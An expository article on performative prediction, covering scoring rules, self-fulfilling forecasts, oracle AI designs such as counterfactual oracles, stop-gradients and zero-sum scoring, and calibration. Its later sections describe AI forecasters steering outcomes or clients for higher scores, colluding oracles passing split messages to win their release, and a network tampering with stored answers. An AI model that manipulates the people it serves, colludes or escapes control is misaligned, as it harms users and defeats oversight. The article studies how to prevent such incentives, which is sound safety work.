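For a yes/no event, the client can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule with a small enough g/g′. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule with g(p) = e^(Kp), for which g/g′ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 50 and f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the best announcement drops from 1 to 0.62, and the event's probability given that announcement is 0.61.

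However, this rule's penalties are extremely uneven. A misreport that costs the forecaster one cent when the true probability is 1/4 costs about $720 million when it is 3/4. An AI system trained on such a rule would have almost no incentive to get the lower probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with an equally strong guarantee has this imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

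With three or more outcomes, even this option is unavailable. Suppose a service forecasts light, normal or heavy traffic. Under any rule, some sets of probabilities would earn an honest forecaster the same score, and together they form a contour line. Moving the announcement a short way along this line barely lowers the score, because the rule's slope hardly changes along it. But drivers might react in a way that moves the truth toward probabilities with a higher honest score, where the same announcement earns more. A yes/no question doesn't allow such moves along a contour line. When L is small, the unavoidable error is at least a constant times L, whichever proper rule the client picks. The constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so the theorem shows that no rule is perfect, but not that the best possible rule would be bad. Nobody has shown that a practical rule comes close to that limit.

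### Is a small error enough?

Oesterheld and colleagues call an announcement honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once it is public, so honest forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Honesty could also mean giving the probability that would have held if the forecaster had said nothing, but a driver who relied on that number would misjudge this evening's traffic.

A reader who knew f and the scoring rule could sometimes undo the exaggeration and convert 0.633 back into 0.607. This fails when the forecaster's best announcement is 1. Under the quadratic rule, any reaction function a + 0.5p with a above 0.25 and at most 0.5 leads the forecaster to announce certainty, although the event's actual probability may be anywhere from just over 75% to 100%.

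Honesty in this sense does not determine which fixed point the forecaster brings about. In the bank-run example, the quadratic rule gives an expected score of 0.82 at the 10% and 90% fixed points but 0.52 at the 60% one, because a run is harder to predict when its probability is 60%. In general, a fixed point that lies between two others never has the highest expected score. The 2022 post adds that a rule which treats yes and no alike always gives a higher expected score to the fixed point further from 50%.

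The forecaster can also announce probabilities that aren't fixed points. Its best announcement under the quadratic rule is that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 94.6% and scores 0.892. The best forecast at the safe end is about 3%, which makes the true probability about 8% and scores 0.844. The score doesn't depend on the bank's welfare. Announcing a run scores slightly higher only because depositors happen to follow forecasts near 100% a little more closely than forecasts near 0%.

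Suppose the client now adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever there is no run. The rule is still strictly proper, since a forecaster without influence can't affect the bonus and would announce the same number either way. Textbook theory therefore treats the two rules as interchangeable. But the newspaper's AI now does best by announcing about 3%, and the bank probably survives. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves more generally that for either answer to a yes/no question, some strictly proper rule always favours the fixed points that make that answer more likely.

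This choice remains even when the error is small. In the bank-run example, an exponential rule with K = 125 guarantees an error of at most one percentage point. The forecaster's best announcement is about 91.3%, and the actual probability of a run is then about 90.8%. If the client swaps the roles of "run" and "no run" in the same rule, the guarantee is unchanged, but the best announcement is about 9.5% and the actual probability about 9.8%. Both forecasters would pass any reasonable test of honesty, but the first forecast very probably leads to a run that ruins the bank. An error bound therefore protects readers who want to know what will happen, but it protects the people the forecast affects only if every fixed point is acceptable to them or the client knows enough about f to choose the rule accordingly.

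### Forecasts that guide a decision

One way to stop a forecast from influencing what it predicts is to make it conditional on the action taken. A company choosing between two projects could ask for each one's chance of success if chosen. If the forecast affects success only through the choice of project, these probabilities don't depend on what the forecaster announces. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast then always exists, even where an unconditional forecast would make itself wrong.

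Standard scoring rules can still reward lying. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a company chooses whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company picks the first, and the expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the first, the company picks the second, and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The forecast for the second project is correct and nobody tests the false one, so a track record of such forecasts would look excellent.

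In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which rules make an expert reveal both the best option and its likely results. The central idea in this line of work is to tie the expert's pay to the client's success. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy payment, capped below the smallest difference in expected success between any two options, so that it can never change which option the expert recommends. With a cap of 0.2 in the example, the expert earns 0.65 by being honest and about 0.41 by lying. To set the cap, the client must know a lower limit for the smallest difference. The method also fails if the forecast has effects outside the client's decision, as when depositors read it in the newspaper.

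### Paying for the error alone

The pull towards predictable outcomes comes from the variance term, so a client could try to pay for the error and ignore the variance. No ordinary strictly proper rule can do this, because G would have to be flat, and a strictly convex function never is. Boeken and colleagues get round the difficulty by scoring a batch of outcomes together. (Zero-sum contests between forecasters, as in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), are a separate remedy.) If a forecaster announces p on n occasions and the event happens on a fraction r of them, the penalty is

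(p − r)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation, since r will usually differ from the true probability even when the forecast is perfect. On average, the penalty exactly equals the squared error for any n of at least 2.

Suppose a forecaster announces 1 on fifty evenings when f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and the road jams on forty of them. The penalty is 0.04 − 0.003, or about 0.037. Announcing 0.6 and seeing thirty jams gives a lower penalty, −0.005, so the forecaster no longer has an incentive to exaggerate. But the reaction function must be the same on all fifty evenings, and drivers who remember past forecasts may change how they react. The method also doesn't work for a single bank run, which happens once or not at all. Even a newspaper that covered many similar banks would expect a penalty of zero at each of the three fixed points, so it would have no reason to choose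 the 10% forecast over the 90% one.

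## Can a predictor be built to disregard its own influence?

A client who hires a human forecaster can change little except the pay, but a developer who builds an AI forecaster can also change how it learns and which questions it answers. The developer might try to make it disregard its own influence altogether. Much of the work on this concerns oracle AI, which only answers questions. Such a system still has influence when it is cut off from the internet and from machinery, because people read its answers and act on them.

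### Self-fulfilling forecasts that nobody planned

In 2019 Demski published a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a company whose machine learns to predict whatever its users ask about. An intern worries that several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician answers that ordinary learning algorithms don't look for such predictions. They move each output towards what was observed before, and may cycle forever. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders earn most by foreseeing what nobody else expects and can therefore profit from causing surprises. Demski later wrote that the ending was partly meant to suggest that none of the characters had got it right.

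In one of Demski's examples, a machine and its user reach a fixed point together, although no one plans it and the learning algorithm never searches for one. The user often asks the machine what they will do next, and tends to follow the answer if they can see how. This makes the user a little more predictable. Training then strengthens the predictions that worked best as suggestions, which makes the user's behaviour still more regular.

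*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) suggests that a predictor would by default model itself like any other object, with no special tendency to make its own forecasts come true. Critics replied that training favours simple models, and that a model with one description of the prediction process is simpler than a model with two. They also expected training to select models that find fixed points, since those models' forecasts come true.

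In a sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell describes how a predictor could reach a fixed point without recognising itself. If it treats some machine's forecasts as always correct, it may keep revising its prediction of the future until that machine's forecast and the outcome agree. Nested simulations can have the same effect. Suppose the traffic service's model contains a copy of the service, which contains another copy, and so on until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and announces nothing. The next copy out computes the chance of a jam if no forecast is announced. Each layer beyond it acts like another round of retraining, so the forecasts approach the fixed point of 0.5.

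### A correct forecast can be arbitrarily bad

In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong shows how far a correct forecast can be from what would have happened without it. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the final gift. The donor then gives one pound less than predicted, or nothing if the prediction is zero. The only correct prediction is zero, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead gives one pound more than predicted, up to £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect either result.

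The donor's gift differs from the prediction by only a pound, but the prediction strongly influences the gift, because each extra pound predicted adds a pound to it. A forecaster who started at £1,000,000 and corrected each error in turn would need a million rounds to reach zero.

Armstrong doubts that many donors behave like this, since most gifts are already planned. Predictions affect behaviour more when they change what people consider doing. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks an AI for next year's profit, and it answers zero. The owner expects disaster and closes the company, which makes the answer correct. A forecast of ten million might lead the same owner to stake everything on the one risky project that could earn that much. Armstrong fears that a predictor could gradually learn to exploit such reactions, starting with the small ones that ordinary forecasts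 cause.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. Otherwise the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

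The oracle's best answer is the expected value of F, the quantity being predicted, given an erasure. That value can't depend on the answer, because nobody reads an erased answer. The no-influence assumption therefore holds in the only cases where the oracle is rewarded, and the usual proof of honesty works again. The oracle also gains nothing by manipulating its readers, since it gets no reward when its answer is read.

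A counterfactual oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody sees them. For the traffic service, it would announce a jam probability of 0.8 every day, although the road would then jam on only 32% of evenings. This forecast would mislead a driver, but it suits someone looking for dangers to prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help prevent what they predict. It describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

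Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design with 26 fictional companies whose profits, without a public forecast, ran from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the public ones. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. Even a perfect counterfactual oracle has a mean squared error of about 19 in the public rounds.

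The guarantee also depends on what people do after an erasure. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. People must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which they read the second one's answer. The automatic scorer must be tamper-proof. Commuters used to a daily forecast may behave differently on a morning without one than they did before the service existed, and the oracle would learn how they behave when a forecast is missing. Learning is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased, getting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions.

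### Blocking the gradient

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. If the announcement p changes the true probability to f(p), the slope of the expected score has two parts:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first part of the slope pulls the announcement towards the truth. The second, the forecaster's stake times its influence, rewards steering the outcome. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study what happens without the second part. The system still uses its world model to work out f(p), but training treats the result as a constant when computing the slope. Under the usual scoring rules g′(p) is positive, so the announcement can settle only where f(p) = p.

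If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the forecaster is scored by the quadratic rule, then at the fixed point of 0.6 the first part is zero and the second is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so ordinary gradient descent keeps raising the announcement until it reaches 1. With the second part blocked, the announcement stays at 0.6. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the forecaster with the second part blocked allows for people's reactions, so its announcements match the resulting probabilities.

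But blocking the gradient does not select a good fixed point. In the bank-run example, the starting forecast still determines whether training ends at 10% or 90%. The developer can also accidentally restore the incentive to steer. Suppose another bank has a fairly safe fixed point at 30% and a disastrous one at 90%. Honest forecasts at these points earn 0.58 and 0.82 under the quadratic rule, so a developer who trains many forecasters and keeps the highest scorers will keep those that cause runs. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, lists such selection among the ways manipulation can arise even if no gradient runs through a forecast's effects. A system could also steer by searching through possible answers for the one with the highest expected score.

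In *Partial Agency*, Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) already blocks some influence. Suppose a network could give a slightly wrong answer today that made tomorrow's question much easier. Training would weaken the parts of the network that produced the error. A correct answer tomorrow would strengthen every part that helped produce it, including parts that had nothing to do with the trick, so the parts behind the trick may not regain what they lost. Reinforcement learning would reward the trick, because it gives earlier actions credit for later results.

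Demski presents this as a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can formalise it. One reply describes a network that develops its own goals during training and eventually tampers with the computer memory that stores the correct answers. In the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson doubts that training on historical data, which forecasts can't affect, can give a system incentives that carry over to cases where its forecasts do have effects.

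### A flat fee and an audit

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers fining forecasters who misreport. An audit catches them with a probability that grows with the distance between the forecast and the event's original probability. Suppose the original probability is 0.6, a forecast of p again changes it to 0.3 + 0.5p, and the score is minus the squared error. If the chance of being caught equals the square of the distance, the best forecast under a fine of c is 0.6 + 0.05/c. A fine of 1, as large as the worst possible squared error, lowers the best forecast from 1 to 0.65, and a fine of 5 lowers it to 0.61. No fine removes the exaggeration completely, because the audit almost never catches a very small misreport.

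Chan proposes replacing the scoring rule with a flat fee. The forecaster's pay then depends on the forecast only through the audit, so the forecaster does best by being honest. However, the auditor must be able to tell how far the forecast is from the truth. Internal documents might reveal what a human expert or a bank believed, but Chan finds it unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

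The flat fee also rewards an inaccurate forecast when the forecast defeats itself. In one of Chan's models, a forecast near 0 or 1 moves the true probability towards one half, for example when supporters of an apparently certain winner stay at home. If a candidate's original chance is 90%, the audited forecaster announces 90%, and the chance falls to about 64%.

### One forecast for each decision

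John_Maxwell's sequel proposes asking the predictor first what would happen if people ignored the forecast and took no action, then what would happen if they took a particular action. As in the choice between two projects, a predictor scored on accuracy can gain by misreporting the effects of an action that nobody takes.

*Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The most accurate single forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the unit withholds the care. Asking for one forecast with extra care and one without doesn't solve the problem. An honest forecast has an expected squared loss of 0.09 without extra care and 0.16 with it. The predictor therefore does better by announcing a 90% risk without the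 care and, say, 95% with it, so that the unit withholds the care.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem affects every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, when there is one predictor and the client always takes the action that looks best. The client can avoid the problem by choosing at random, giving every action some chance, and dividing the score by the probability of the action chosen. Each action then counts equally in the expected score, whatever the predictor announces. But the hospital would have to withhold useful care from some patients at random, and a developer would need huge amounts of data to learn about actions that people rarely take.

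### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors for conditional forecasts and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The client scores only the forecasts for the action taken. With two predictors and squared loss, the first one's expected pay is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for that action and q is the true probability. Each predictor's expected loss also includes the variance of the outcome, q(1 − q), but this is the same for both and cancels. A predictor therefore gains nothing by steering the client towards an action whose results are easier to predict.

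In the hospital example, two honest predictors each have an expected score of zero whether or not the patient gets extra care. Suppose one instead reports a 95% risk with extra care. Hudson's main decision rule considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, so the hospital relies on the other predictor's 20% and provides the care. The dishonest predictor's expected score is then −0.5625, and the other's is +0.5625.

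Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and it concerns equilibria, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Under this decision rule, the client takes the truly best action in every equilibrium, and every predictor is honest about that action.

The proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor never expects a score below zero, whichever action the client takes, because no forecast has a better expected score than the truth. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor must expect exactly zero. If one predictor overrates a poor action and the client takes it, a rival could expect more than zero by telling the truth about that action without changing the client's choice. If a predictor underrates the best action, a rival could expect more than zero by telling the truth about it, which would make the client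 choose it, so neither case can be an equilibrium.

A second theorem shows that any scoring rule that gives these incentives and treats actions, outcomes and predictors alike must have the same zero-sum form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

A comment on an earlier post, *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, compares the design to Robin Hanson's conditional prediction markets without a subsidy. A subsidised market pays traders for improving on an initial forecast. Traders would then prefer the client to take the action with the worst initial forecast, because correcting that forecast would pay the most.

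Hudson tested the design on an artificial problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated client with random preferences favoured actions with higher expected utility. Hudson set up the training to reward the models for influencing the client's choice. Without zero-sum scoring, they became very accurate about whichever action the client took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The client's utility stopped improving at about that point. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the client's utility kept increasing.

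A second experiment retrained models that had learned to manipulate the client. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more fully than blocking the gradient through the client's choice. Competition against an exact copy worked about as well as blocking the gradient. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of predictors. They support the theory about incentives, but the setting was far simpler than any real market or hospital.

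### What the predictors know, and what else they want

The theorem depends on its assumption about what the predictors know. Suppose a company wants the project with the best chance of success. Both predictors know that project B has a 60% chance. Project A has a one-in-four chance of being a project that succeeds 40% of the time, and otherwise it cannot succeed. The first predictor knows that A's chance of success is 40%, while the second knows only the odds and honestly announces 10%. If the first is also honest, the company picks B and both predictors score zero. If the first instead announces 61% for A, the company picks A. The first predictor's announcement is then off by 21 percentage points and the second's by 30, so the first has an expected score of about 0.046. The company ends up with a 40% chance of success instead of 60%.

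The second predictor could defend itself by announcing 40% for A, since A is chosen only when the first predictor knows that A isn't hopeless. But it would have to work out its rival's strategy, and 40% would no longer be its own estimate of A's chances. In Hudson's experiments, models whose forecasts differed slightly didn't become dishonest. However, the differences came from randomly switching off parts of one network, and neither model had information that the other lacked.

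The theorem also assumes that forecasts influence outcomes only by changing the client's choice. Suppose depositors read just one of two AI forecasts of a bank run. That AI can gain by announcing 90% when its rival has announced 10%, because its forecast comes true and the rival's is off by 80 points. The economist in Demski's story worries that a predictor can profit in this way, by causing what its competitors don't expect.

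Even a conditional forecast can leave room for influence if the actions are too broad. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, so the predictor can still affect the choice of dish. Describing the options in more detail makes the list longer, but the person asking can repeatedly compare two halves of the list and keep the better one, which finds the best of 1,024 options in ten comparisons. Reading the forecasts is harder to speed up. Hudson notes that people already struggle to evaluate a forecast with ten or more possible outcomes.

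Two predictors that only maximize their own scores can't both profit from collusion, because one predictor's gain is the other's loss. With three or more predictors, cooperation can help. If the client averages the forecasts and every predictor underrates the best action, a single predictor may be unable to correct the average, but all the others together can expose one that misreports.

Collusion is more dangerous when predictors have goals besides their score. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two oracles that are each limited to five bits, so together they can pick out one of 1,024 answers. Each half may be harmless on its own, but the combined message could persuade its readers to release both oracles. Zero-sum scoring does not protect against this if both oracles' goals rank release above any score they could lose.

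### A predictor with no stake in the consequences

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to explain the world without acting in it to pursue goals. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine that answers questions, and both are supposed to represent their own uncertainty. This design is most clearly appealing when the data and the question determine one correct probability, as with "Will there be a run if nobody publishes a forecast?", because the system then has no freedom to choose an answer for its consequences. In the bank example, however, "Will there be a run after the newspaper publishes your answer?" has three correct answers, so something other than accuracy must decide between them.

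Demski thinks that a system which only adjusted its beliefs to fit the world would be relatively safe, but that ignoring its own impact "creates its own set of dangers". If many people trusted its forecasts, it could make a bad self-fulfilling forecast even with no incentive to look for one. Demski would rather have predictors tell users when several forecasts would each come true if made, leave important decisions to people, and take some responsibility for choosing well when a choice is unavoidable. The newspaper's AI could tell its editor privately that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. If the editor printed all three, depositors would react to the list, and the reaction function for a single published number doesn't describe that reaction.

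## Does good calibration still show that a forecaster can be trusted?

People can check an AI forecaster's record without knowing how it learned. They usually check its calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. If its forecasts can't affect the weather, a long calibrated record is good evidence that users can take its probabilities at face value. But a forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing anything about the future, and one that can influence outcomes can become calibrated by bringing about what it forecast.

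### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Such a forecaster has a single probability distribution, Π, over everything he might observe. Each day he announces the probability of rain under Π, given what he knows. Someone selects days by a rule that uses only information available the day before, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days that follow a wet day". By the theorem, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the gap between the average forecast and the share of wet days among them shrinks to zero with probability one under Π.

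The proof treats the forecaster's errors as winnings in a fair game. Under Π, each day's error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast, has an expected value of zero, whatever happened before. Each error also has a variance of at most ¼, so the average error tends to zero as the number of days grows.

However, "probability one" means probability under Π, so the theorem describes only the forecaster's opinion of his own record. It still holds if his forecasts influence the outcome in ways he foresees. If he believes that the chance of rain will be f(p) once he announces p, then coherence requires him to announce a fixed point, a p for which f(p) = p. But the theorem does not rule out miscalibration caused by influence that Π leaves out.

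Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks tomorrow is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and 80% of days turn out warmer than he forecast. His probability distribution Π still gives each day an even chance of being warmer, whatever happened before. He must therefore attribute the record to chance, and he is incoherent if he corrects his forecasts because of it. Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that no finite run of errors can refute a claim about the infinite long run. Someone who really had a complete Π would also have decided in advance how to respond to every possible record. These points support coherence as an ideal, but they give an outsider no reason to share the forecaster's confidence.

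### A rainmaker who reads the forecast

Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that some coherent distribution would stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none does. He made the frequency of rain depend on the forecast through a function with no fixed point, so whichever number the forecaster keeps announcing, the frequency of rain after it approaches a different number.

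Dawid's reply the same year contains a simpler construction, which *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) also uses. An imaginary rainmaker makes it rain on every day when the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeps every other day dry. Each forecast is therefore at least 50 percentage points away from how often it rains on the days that forecast is given. A more sophisticated forecasting formula doesn't help, because the rainmaker can use it to work out the forecast in advance. So no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence of weather.

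Belot proves that such failures are typical in a topological sense. This can be pictured as a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like. One tries to make a given forecaster calibrated on the finished record, and the other tries to prevent this. The second player can always win by following the rainmaker's rule for long enough on each turn. Yet a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of records on which he fails. Belot doubts that rationality can require people to be certain of succeeding at a task where failure is typical.

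"Typical" in this sense doesn't mean likely, and forecasts don't affect the weather, so the result is no reason to distrust a meteorologist. But the city that sends out traffic police whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 0.5 or more follows the rainmaker's rule exactly, even though it isn't trying to prove the forecaster wrong.

### Escaping by chance

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who randomises can make his calibration error as small as he likes in the long run, whatever the rainmaker does. Each day the forecaster assigns probabilities to several possible forecasts and draws one. The rainmaker may know these probabilities and all past forecasts and weather, but must choose the day's weather before seeing the draw.

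Several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result "cannot be true", according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022). Hart's own proof is short and uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which states that in a finite game with randomised strategies, a player can guarantee as much without knowing the opponent's strategy as with knowing it. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could work out each day's chance of rain, round it and announce it, and would end up nearly calibrated. By the theorem, some single strategy must therefore be nearly calibrated against every rainmaker. The proof also shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N, which is 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points and a million days for one point. In this bound the total error over T days grows as T^(2/3), and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond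 $T^{2/3}$* (2026) investigates how far the exponent can be lowered.

Hart's proof doesn't construct the strategy. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains the principle behind one, which is to make today's errors offset earlier ones. Suppose it rained on two more days than predicted when the forecast was 40%, and on three fewer when it was 50%. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4. Rain would worsen the record for 40% and improve the record for 50%, while a dry day would do the opposite. Because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains.

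This calculation uses no information about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" and suggest that its ease may partly explain why so many published forecasters are well calibrated. So a calibrated record doesn't show that the forecaster understands the subject, even when the forecasts don't influence the outcome.

### Forecasting by correcting past errors

A forecaster can do almost as well without randomising. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, imagine a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. The sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, where a positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one is a bet against it. If S(p) is continuous, the forecaster has a safe reply:

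- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p, so that the sceptic bets nothing.
- If S(p) is always positive, announce 1, so that a bet on rain can't make money.
- If S(p) is always negative, announce 0.

The sceptic's capital never grows, whatever the outcome. To pass a statistical test, the forecaster expresses the test as a betting strategy and then applies this rule.

In the simplest version, from *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), the stake is the sum of all past errors (outcomes minus forecasts). A forecaster who announces 0 whenever this sum is zero, including on the first day, repeats yesterday's weather every day after that. After T days, the average forecast differs from the share of wet days by at most 1/T. The forecaster passes this test almost perfectly, but the test is clearly too easy.

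Calibration requires agreement at each level of the forecast, so past errors should count for more if they came from forecasts close to p. One suitable stake is

S(p) = Σ (1 − |p − pᵢ|)(yᵢ − pᵢ),

where pᵢ and yᵢ are the forecast and outcome on day i. The table shows this method against the rainmaker, starting from 0.5.

| Day | Forecast | Weather | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Dry | −0.500 |
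| 2 | 0.000 | Rain | +1.000 |
| 3 | 0.500 | Dry | −0.500 |
| 4 | 0.250 | Rain | +0.750 |
| 5 | 0.583 | Dry | −0.583 |
| 6 | 0.358 | Rain | +0.642 |
| 7 | 0.540 | Dry | −0.540 |
| 8 | 0.403 | Rain | +0.597 |

After the first day, the only error is negative, so S(p) is negative everywhere and the forecaster announces 0. On day 3, the first error has weight 1 at p = 0.5 and the second has weight ½, so the weighted errors cancel there. The later forecasts approach 0.5 from both sides.

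The method works because S(p)(y − p) is never positive at the announced p, whether or not it rains. A new error therefore never reinforces the old ones, so S(p) stays between −√T and √T for every p. After 10,000 days, the average weighted error is at most 0.01. Perdomo and Recht stress that this holds even if someone chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

As in the police example, anyone who knows the rule can still work out the weather from the exact forecast. But Vovk and colleagues point out that once the forecasts are close enough to 0.5, someone who measures them with limited precision can't tell the wet days from the dry ones.

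### Who moves first?

Whether a forecaster can guarantee calibration depends on what the outcome may respond to and how finely the test separates forecasts. An exact test evaluates each announced number separately, while a smooth test pools nearby numbers using weights that change gradually.

| What the outcome may depend on | Exact test | Smooth test |
|---|---|---|
| The past and the odds of each announcement | Randomised methods can guarantee a pass | Deterministic methods can guarantee a pass |
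| The announcement itself | No method can guarantee a pass | Deterministic methods can guarantee a pass |

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts leaky if whoever controls the outcome sees them first. They suggest responding to the rainmaker by announcing 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains every other day, which matches forecasts of about 50%, although each forecast taken separately is as wrong as before. They prove that deterministic methods can pass smooth tests against any strategy, including one that responds to the forecast.

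A published forecast is always leaky. Drivers respond to the number the traffic service announces, regardless of what other numbers it might have drawn. Foster and Vohra's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to forecasts that influence events when people read them.

Some users lose nothing when a smooth test replaces the exact one. As Foster and Hart argue, a traveller whose response changes gradually with the forecast doesn't need to distinguish 69.9% from 70%. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% will carry it on every dry day in the example and leave it at home whenever it rains, so they would have done much better by reversing the rule. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that exact calibration rules this out, because a user who treats exactly calibrated forecasts as true probabilities has no regret in the long run, meaning that no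 fixed change in the response to each forecast would have done noticeably better.

### A sentence about its own price

The same difficulty arises in mathematics. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The method must set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

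A sentence that is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 80 cents resembles Caie's proposition P, with 0.8 in place of one half. Garrabrant and colleagues take a series of such sentences, one for each day, and prove that their prices on those days approach 80 cents. If the prices stayed well below that, the sentences would be true and traders could profit by buying them. If the prices stayed well above it, the sentences would be false and traders could profit by selling them.

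Traders can't exploit the jump at exactly 80 cents, because their trades must vary continuously with the price. Vovk and colleagues place the same restriction on their sceptic, and here too it allows suitable prices to exist. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the situation to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks someone how confident they are that their confidence in this same claim will be below 80% tomorrow morning. The person's best answer is so close to 80% that only the scanner can detect which side it is on.

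### Perfect calibration with the worst possible accuracy

Forecasts can be calibrated overall but too high for young patients and too low for old ones, because the errors cancel out. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within many groups as well as overall. Perdomo adapts it to forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. A test c assigns each case a weight c(x, p) between −1 and 1, depending on its features x and the forecast p. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated to within ε if, for every test in a chosen collection, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) lies between −ε and ε, where y is the outcome and the average is taken over the data that results from using the predictor.

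Perdomo proves that such predictors can always be found efficiently. The developer runs an online method such as defensive forecasting, observes the real outcome after each forecast, and saves the rule used in each round. The final predictor picks one of the saved rules at random for each new case. With 100 tests and a million rounds, the method guarantees an ε of about 0.02 with 95% confidence.

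The proof allows people's reactions to change abruptly when the forecast changes slightly, which the convergence theorem for retraining does not. It assumes that forecasts affect only outcomes, not features, and that the reaction to each forecast stays the same over time. For example, a forecast may change a patient's treatment but not their age or medical history. The tests in Perdomo's applications must vary continuously with the forecast, for the same reason that the sceptic's stakes must.

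With suitable tests, a performatively multicalibrated predictor is also performatively stable under squared loss. But a stable predictor can still be a poor one. In the simplest example, f(p) = p, announcing a probability p makes the event happen with probability p. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 and one who always announces 1 are then both perfectly calibrated, but the first has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest possible here, and the second has an error of 0. No calibration test can detect a problem with the first.

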